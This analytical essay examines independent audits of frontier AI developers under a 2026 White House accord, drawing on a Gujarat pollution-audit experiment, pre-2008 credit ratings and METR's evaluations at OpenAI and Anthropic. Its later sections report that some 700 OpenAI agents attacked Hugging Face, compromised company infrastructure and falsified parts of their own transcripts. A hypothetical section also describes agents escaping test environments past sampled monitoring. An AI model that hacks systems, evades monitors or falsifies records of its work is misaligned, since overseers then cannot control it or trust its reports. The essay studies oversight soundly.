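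The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". The companies under audit will therefore help write the audit criteria, and three of them were already planning for SAFA to set auditors' qualifications. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

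In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, pointed out that the accord uses the word "will" only in the promise to meet. The official noted that the signatories merely "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the accord also says that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That commitment is firm, but the accord describes the steps themselves only loosely.

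### An auditor first, standards a month later

The December dates make the accord more concrete, because from New Year anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. However, Reuters' report of the meeting names no auditors and gives no date for a first audit.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies must hire their auditors by the end of December but don't need minimum standards for their controls until the end of January. An auditor who starts work in December may have no agreed standards to audit against, and the company may well ask for help writing them. That help would probably improve the controls, but the auditor would later have to judge its own work. A company could avoid this problem by hiring one firm to advise on the controls and another to audit them.

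### What each company decides for itself

The most detailed criticism of the accord's audit layer comes from Avani Desai, whose firm, Schellman, sells accredited assessments of AI systems. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) called the accord encouraging but said that it does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman would gain from rules that favoured accredited assessors.

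Commentators without a similar interest found the same gaps. The accord sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test, names no agency to supervise compliance and creates no penalties, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

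A company could choose a university laboratory, a large accounting firm or a newly opened consultancy as its auditor, even one that gets half its income from the company and hopes to be hired again. The company also decides how long the auditor may stay and which systems and records the auditor may see. The accord leaves some of its main terms undefined. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Luiza Jarovsky, who specialises in AI governance, pointed to "alignment" and "robust internal controls" as examples.

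The auditors report to the board committee. None of the four layers requires the company to publish a report or send it to the government, so a damaging report could stay inside the company.

If an evaluation finds a problem, the board committee should make sure the company fixes it. But the four layers set no deadline for the fix and do not require the company to hold back a model in the meantime. Desai imagines an evaluator who finds a serious security flaw in a frontier model, and a developer who disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope of the work. Under the accord, such a dispute would presumably go to the board committee, whose members are company directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

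### Two companies that both comply

Suppose two developers each run thousands of AI agents internally and use monitoring software to catch any agent that tries to leave its test environment. The first company's software checks a random 1% of the agents' sessions. Its auditor's only task is to find out whether the company follows its written procedure. The auditor reads the procedure, examines the logs, confirms that the software checked 1% of sessions and that engineers followed up every alert, and issues a clean report.

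The second company's software checks every session. The company's auditor also has to test whether the software catches escapes, and so stages 50 without warning the engineers. The software catches 41. The auditor reports the nine failures, and the company begins to fix them.

Both companies then truthfully announce that an independent external auditor has assessed whether their controls are operating as intended. Readers who believe the announcements can conclude that each company hired someone who examined some of its controls, but they cannot tell what the auditors tested, whether they found problems or which company is safer.

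Publishing only the conclusions would make matters worse, because readers would see a clean report for the first company and nine failures for the second. Yet if the first auditor had staged the same 50 escapes in separate sessions, a check of 1% of sessions would have had about a 60% chance of missing all of them, even if the software detected every escape in the sessions it checked.

Desai recommends that reports state their scope, limits and main findings, and that assessors explain their methods and disclose their commercial ties to the company. With that information, a reader could see that the first auditor never tested whether the software catches anything. The reader still could not conclude that the second company is safe, because its auditor did not look at biological weapons, for example, and real escapes may be harder to catch than staged ones.

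Some auditors are already trying to combine the two kinds of check. Desai mentions a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

### The case for the accord

Zuckerberg and Huang, who had publicly opposed the draft executive order on a supervised standards body, signed the accord and so endorsed outside audits. The Western Journal reported that Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step". He may have conceded little by signing, because the accord begins by making every company responsible for its own technology, which was already his position. Even so, Meta will now find it harder to argue that outside audits are unreasonable in principle.

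Anthropic and OpenAI had less to concede. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), a Bloomberg report, says both had already committed to independent evaluators. Nautilus reported that earlier in September Amodei had called for regulation that would include permanent embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman had committed OpenAI to hosting them. The accord's "external auditor or evaluator", by contrast, could be someone who visits once a year.

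Leaving the choice of auditor to the companies also has advantages. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord for letting laboratories pick a specialist without waiting for the government to license one. There is also a political argument for letting companies choose. Eastland reported that Trump officials had distrusted the groups best suited to review frontier models because many reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. A government that licensed auditors could have refused to license those groups. The accord lets companies hire them, though it also lets companies hire less demanding auditors.

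According to Business Standard, the board committee is meant to stop safety from remaining a technical matter inside the engineering department. The committee may prove useful because a director who has received a report of a serious problem cannot easily deny knowing about it later. The Cato Institute article adds that audits could help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. But because directors cannot be blamed for ignoring warnings they never received, the company has a reason to keep embarrassing subjects out of the auditor's scope.

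The accord also says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that had worked with auditors for a year would find it hard to tell Congress that audits are impractical. Crowell & Moring note that the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that OpenAI supports, already contains many of the accord's elements. Illinois has gone further and made audits a legal requirement from 2028. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that nobody was contemplating a federal law in the near future.

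### Who could enforce it

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety on their own terms and face no stated consequences for a breach, Nautilus reported. Mehta, who used to work on AI policy at Google, thinks companies have good reasons to comply anyway, above all the need to win public trust.

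Mehta also pointed to the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive business practices. A company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers. This power works best against specific promises, because it is much easier to prove that a company had hired no auditor by 31 December than that its controls were not "robust".

The promise about hacking is also fairly specific. Each company should have controls to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine notes that this wording followed several such incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Another incident would at least suggest that the controls had failed, though the company could reply that it had promised to have controls without claiming they were perfect.

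The commission would also have to be willing to bring a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that, according to Crowell & Moring, coordinates federal AI policy. He is well placed to know what the companies promised, but he would have to accuse companies his task force is working with. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer-protection laws and do not have that difficulty.

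The former CFIUS official suggests a stricter test, based on the legal requirement that the security agreements CFIUS negotiates be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The official thinks the accord contains promising ideas but leaves others to create those conditions.

### The promises of July 2023

President Biden had tried something similar three years earlier, in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Depp and Fist (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, considered this meaningful because the seven included most of the companies able to build frontier systems. Four of them have also signed Trump's accord.

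In 2023 the companies promised that both their own staff and outsiders would test models before release. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the promise did not say what the testing would look like or who would do it. A developer that let one outside expert try a model for a week could claim to have kept the promise. By 2026 outsiders were testing some models before release, but Nguyen and colleagues noted that access was still at the developers' discretion. The Biden administration had acknowledged that the commitments would need to be backed by new laws and enforcement, but in late 2026 Congress was still considering a bill.

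Trump's accord has a board committee and, since December, a timetable, but it is otherwise the weaker document. The former CFIUS official found it less detailed than the 2023 commitments. None of its four layers requires an outsider to test a model before release. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December, release a new model in February and let the audit begin in March without missing a deadline.

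## Evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. Companies usually hire their own accountants and food-safety inspectors too. Researchers have measured how this arrangement affects auditors' reports in two markets: pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they ran an experiment, and American credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

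### A field experiment in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by ordering yearly audits of heavily polluting plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

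The court had included several safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

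Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, a random draw put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

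- Random assignment. The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central fund. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from money the researchers had raised, which covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Re-checks. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
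- Pay for accuracy. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, so the plants appeared to comply without seeming suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the limit.

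The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Many firms worked under both systems at once, so the drop was not due to better firms. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a plant assigned to it by lot than at a plant that had hired it. Some false reporting continued, and a suspicious number of particulate readings still fell just under the limit.

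About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports this as a 28% cut. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

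Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because plants had little reason to fear an honest report of a small violation. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

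### What the experiment could not separate

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package because the sample was too small to try each alone, so they have only indirect evidence on the effect of each change. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as pay for accuracy began, but something else could have changed that year. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system when the colleges had recently re-checked their work there, which suggests that re-checks improve accuracy by themselves.

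The economists argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and skip the measurements, or accept a bribe from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business despite the re-checks. An auditor drawn by lot but paid too little could not afford to do the work.

The experiment also did not test a fund that an industry manages for itself, since the polluters neither contributed to the central fund nor ran it. It lasted two years, which may have been too short for the colleges and the auditors to start colluding.

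Gujarat adopted part of the package statewide in 2015. The High Court had to agree, which delayed adoption until three years after the regulator's approval. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But by 2019 the regulator had still not begun the on-site re-checks. Officials did not tell 3ie why. 3ie suggested a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Without re-checks, the regulator cannot easily tell whether the statewide scheme works as well as the experiment did.

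India's national government has since adopted random selection in rules that took effect in August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* (2025). If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's findings prevail. Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment warned that the public rarely sees audit results and the audits could become a formality without disclosure.

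### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. The company or bank that issues a security usually pays for its rating. Before 2008, much of the agencies' growth came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds divided into slices. The lower slices absorb losses first, which protects the upper ones. Investors paid the most for slices with the top grade, AAA, so the bank arranging a deal wanted the AAA slice to be as large as possible.

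The bank shopped for a rating by showing its draft deal to several agencies, comparing their preliminary opinions and hiring the most generous agency. The agencies it turned away earned little or nothing, and investors usually never learned their opinions.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If shopping had been the only problem, the slices with two ratings should have been safer, because they had satisfied both agencies. The paper also found that agencies raised their ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. The agencies were apparently giving clients what they wanted before the clients could leave. An auditor may therefore be favoring its clients even if none of them ever dismisses it.

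Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the ratings of 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) with the output of the rating agency's own model. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that the AAA slices were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied. The deals that looked worst in the model received the largest upward adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. The adjustments made the ratings less accurate than the model alone, whereas sound expert judgment should have made them more accurate.

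*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared the division that issued new ratings with the department at the same agency that monitored them afterwards and had different financial incentives. The ratings division made more favourable assumptions about the same deals, even though the agency had the expertise to see the problem. Under the monitoring department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's key test.

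Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, come closer to isolating the effect of payment. They compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

By late 2008 financial institutions had lost about $520 billion on structured securities, including CDOs, according to figures in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in 2011 that the three big credit rating agencies were "key enablers of the financial meltdown". Moody's, one of the three, had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. The commission blamed pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, but also flawed models, too few staff and weak public oversight.

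Some of these failures would have happened no matter who paid. stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* points out that S&P kept its ratings of existing subprime securities too high between 2007 and 2009, even though it had no fee to gain from doing so and the public was watching closely. The article attributes this to the analysts' lack of skill. An analyst might also hesitate to admit that an earlier rating was wrong, but changing who pays would not have fixed that either.

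### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

The main argument for keeping the issuer-pays system is that issuers have no reason to buy ratings investors don't believe, so a rating agency that thinks ahead should refuse to inflate its ratings.

The Gujarat data give this argument some support. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms hired by the plants they audited. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant margin, but some firms were close to accurate. Firms in the top quarter for accuracy charged about 12% more than those in the bottom quarter, although with so few firms this difference could be due to chance. Plants that hired accurate auditors also received fewer costly penalties. The economists think cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator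 that they had little to hide.

Honest auditors can therefore survive in a market where most auditors are lenient, and careful AI developers might pay more for an honest one. But the developer with the most to hide would hire a lenient auditor instead.

Concern for reputation also restrained agencies less when they rated CDOs than when they rated ordinary bonds. Thousands of companies and governments issued bonds, so an agency could offend any one of them without losing much business. A handful of banks arranged most of the CDOs, so losing one bank meant losing many deals. Financial rules made the problem worse by tying what institutions could hold to the ratings, which, according to stories.finance, gave investors a reason to want inflated ratings too.

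Reforms after the crisis changed the incentives but still let issuers choose their rating agency. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for their reviews upfront, so that they earned something even if the bank chose a competitor. They still had a reason to please the bank, because it would bring more deals. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that rating agencies could sell to issuers, required yearly inspections by the SEC and told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to structured securities, but the final law ordered a study instead, and the SEC never introduced such a system.

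### A model of the auditor's choice

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an auditor knows that a frontier model fails a safety standard. If it reports the failure, it may lose the client. If it issues a false pass, somebody may find out. The false pass pays when

*q* × *F* > *d* × *P*

Here *q* is the chance that an honest report loses the client, *F* is the value of that client's future fees, *d* is the chance that somebody detects a false pass, and *P* is the penalty.

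Suppose an auditor has three developers as clients and expects $8 million in future fees from each. If it honestly fails a developer, it has a 50% chance of losing that client, so honesty costs it $4 million on average. Without re-checks, a false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered. If that happened, the auditor would lose its certification and therefore all three clients, worth $24 million, so the expected penalty is only $1.2 million.

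Random assignment reduces *q*, because a developer can no longer dismiss a strict auditor. The table still includes a 5% chance that the auditor loses the same amount in other ways, such as by losing consulting work. Re-checks increase *d*. If a second team re-checks 20% of audits and catches half of the false passes it examines, the total chance of detection rises to 14.5%.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of honesty (*q* × *F*) | Expected penalty for a false pass (*d* × *P*) | Does a false pass pay? |
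|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | 50% × $8m = $4.0m | 5% × $24m = $1.2m | Yes |
| Random assignment only | 5% × $8m = $0.4m | 5% × $24m = $1.2m | No |
| Re-checks only | 50% × $8m = $4.0m | 14.5% × $24m = $3.5m | Yes, narrowly |
| Both | 5% × $8m = $0.4m | 14.5% × $24m = $3.5m | No |
| Both, but developers jointly control the list of auditors | 20% × $24m = $4.8m | 14.5% × $24m = $3.5m | Yes |

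Random assignment alone appears to be enough to make honest auditing more profitable, but the margin is thin. An auditor that passes every model without testing also saves the cost of the tests. If that saves $1 million, the total gain from a false pass is $1.4 million, more than the expected penalty of $1.2 million. With re-checks as well, honest auditing is still more profitable by a comfortable margin.

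In the last row, the developers pay into a common fund and can jointly remove an auditor from the approved list. A strict auditor then risks losing all three clients. Even a 20% chance of removal makes the false pass worthwhile again, so a fund that the industry controls could be worse than separate contracts.

The model covers deliberate lying, but much bias is unconscious. Random assignment should help with unconscious bias too, because the auditor has less to lose from an unwelcome result. A penalty for lying probably helps less, because the auditor does not think it is lying.

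### How far the evidence carries over to frontier AI

Duflo and colleagues had 42 audit firms available in their first year, and an auditor needed only about three days a year at each plant. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen major developers and few firms able to audit them, and an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Reassigning auditors by lottery every year would waste much of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases. An outside body could assign an auditor for a fixed term of, say, three years, which the developer could neither end early nor renew. This would work even if there were so few firms that the assignment was barely random, because the protection comes mainly from not letting the developer choose its auditor.

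Auditors would still need the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend, because in a small field with very high salaries the prospect of a job at the developer could be worth more to them than the audit fee.

Measurement is a harder problem, because two honest teams could disagree about whether an AI model gives dangerous help to a weapons builder. In Gujarat, the limits were numerical and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large gap between two readings was good evidence of false reporting. If AI auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with the re-check, they might report whatever they expected the other team to say. Pay for accuracy is therefore the part of the package least suited to frontier AI, at least until testers agree on how to measure the dangers.

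Re-checks can still answer narrower questions. A second team could rerun the auditor's tests on the same version of the model and inspect the logs to see whether the auditor did the work it described. An outside body could also plant a known fault, such as by switching off a safeguard in a test copy of the model, and see whether the auditor notices. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Missing the fault would show that the auditor had done poor work, even if nobody can say exactly how dangerous the real model is, while finding it would show only that the auditor can find faults of that kind.

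An honest auditor may also wrongly pass a model because the company has deceived the auditor, or because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, which they say is not yet feasible. Better incentives encourage auditors to look harder, but auditors would still lack the methods needed to reach that level.

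Gujarat's regulator could also tolerate some mistakes, because a plant that wrongly passed one year could fail the next. Cutting false passes from 29% to 5% was a great success there, but a 5% rate would be alarming if a single false pass could lead to the release of a model that helps somebody start a pandemic. A second independent audit would help with the few most dangerous capabilities. If each auditor missed 5% of failures, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one failure in 400. In practice they would share methods and blind spots, so they would both miss more than that.

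Disasters are also too rare to be a reliable way of catching bad auditors. Overrated securities began to default within a few years, but a dangerous AI model might cause no visible harm for years and then cause a great deal at once. No audit firm could pay for such harm, so the threat of a lawsuit would add little to *P*. Firms have to be penalized when a re-check finds bad work, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, similar to the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002.

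Paying auditors from a central fund should carry over well to frontier AI, provided contributions are compulsory and developers have no say in which auditors the fund pays. The fee also has to cover the full cost of the work, which for a frontier model includes a lot of computing.

All these remedies make audit reports more honest, but Gujarat's dirtiest plants probably reduced their pollution only because the regulator could act on those reports.

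## METR, FrontierMath and outside evaluation on the developers' terms

Outside evaluators of frontier AI usually get access because the developer has invited them, unlike the auditors in Gujarat's factories, who got in through a court order. In the two routes Kalkar and colleagues describe, a company either volunteers for an evaluation or commissions and pays for one. The company controls the terms in both cases.

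The developer and the evaluator agree on what the evaluator may examine, for how long, and what it must keep confidential. The evaluator then tests the model or reads internal records, often in a hurry. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of "razor-thin" deadlines and of developers that withheld details about their models. The developer reads the draft before publication and can ask for corrections and remove confidential material. Under some agreements, it can veto the whole report.

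METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the best-documented example. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also publishes the main terms of its investigations, so outsiders can see what access it got and what it gave up in return.

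### What METR accepts from developers

METR gets most of its income from donations. According to METR's website, its supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED; the Pew Charitable Trusts; the Packard Foundation; Schmidt Sciences; individuals from the trading firm Jane Street; and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, has said that it puts independence and trustworthiness first when choosing its funding.

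METR accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units by which companies charge for model use. The tokens don't enrich anyone at METR, but if a developer stopped providing them, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less. It could pay the list price, but then large sums from its donors would go to the companies it evaluates.

METR also has strict secrecy rules, which it described in February (METR, 2026). Its policy sorts information into six levels, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. METR also instructs staff not to comment on a laboratory based on non-public information. Developers would be unlikely to give METR access without such rules. But a researcher who notices something worrying outside the agreed scope may have no good way to tell the public.

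### FrontierMath, a test that the developer owned

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows what can happen when an evaluator takes a developer's money. It consists of several hundred original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced it in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

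On the same day, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. Until then, neither the public nor many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had known about it. A pseudonymous forum post drew attention to the arrangement in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

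Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to about 50 that Epoch was holding out for testing. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement. The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had used a different version the previous December, probably with more computing power. The harm was that outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for a result they had believed to be independent. A developer can also gain from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it, for example by learning which skills earn a high score.

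After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell contributors from the start who was paying and who would see their work. It also published details of OpenAI's ownership and access, kept the held-out solutions to itself and ran its own tests of new models. These changes let readers judge the conflict of interest but did not remove it, because OpenAI still owned most of the original problems.

Epoch AI presents itself as a neutral source of evidence that takes no stance on AI policy and does no lobbying. Political neutrality did not prevent this conflict of interest, which was commercial. The contributors might have accepted the funding if they had known about it, but they could not make that choice because of the secrecy clause.

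### Six days inside OpenAI

In late July 2026 OpenAI invited METR to investigate how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

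OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier article, such as how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. That question was fair, but it was also the most likely to shift some blame away from the company.

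The limits prevented METR from examining the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. METR also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to fix the problem. It could therefore explain what the agents had done but not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

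METR originally planned a two-day visit and received about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more. METR ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.

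METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. That comes to roughly $22,000 per researcher per day on site, probably far more than their pay. Many of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the agents under investigation had also run on Sol. METR warned that its AI assistants had much worse judgment than human researchers and that their work was hard to check.

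OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, though METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of its work. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased others. After further comments from OpenAI, METR edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

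METR admitted in a footnote that its researchers knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its substantive claims. Still, an evaluator that charges nothing depends on developers to invite it back, much as a paid auditor depends on clients to renew its contracts.

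The findings were nevertheless embarrassing for OpenAI. METR reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts, which they did in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. A company that wanted a whitewash would not have given METR this evidence, let alone invited it back to look at more. OpenAI also wrote its own report on the incident, drawing partly on METR's work. METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so METR's involvement is not evidence that OpenAI's account is right.

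### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR much more time to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR again took no payment but used free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

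METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

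METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal for such an important question.

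Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

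The safety argument for redaction is reasonable, but it covers the same facts as the commercial one, and Anthropic decided what to redact. McCandlish, as Responsible Scaling Officer, also helps approve the company's risk assessments. A reader cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped a rival, embarrassed the company or both. METR's description of the missing evidence helps, but a neutral person who could read the full text and rule on disputed redactions would help more.

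Cotra, who had worked on the OpenAI investigation, had argued in a personal capacity in September that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments they cannot inspect (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra, 2026). There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify or refute. In accounting, readers can often trust an auditor's signature because they know which rules the auditor applied. No such rules exist yet for assessing AI risk, so readers of a METR assessment need to see the evidence.

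METR also publicly criticized Anthropic on the same day. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic had said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but still less than twofold. METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

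The small difference between 1.97 and 2 bears on whether Anthropic had reached one of its own warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A fully independent reviewer with only the public report could not have made this criticism, which depended on access that Anthropic granted on its own terms.

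METR had also criticized Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the sample and questions were too weak to provide much evidence about overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR more access over the following months, which shows that a critical review need not end the relationship. However, this is only one evaluator and one developer, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when approval from a known critic is more useful than approval from a friendly evaluator.

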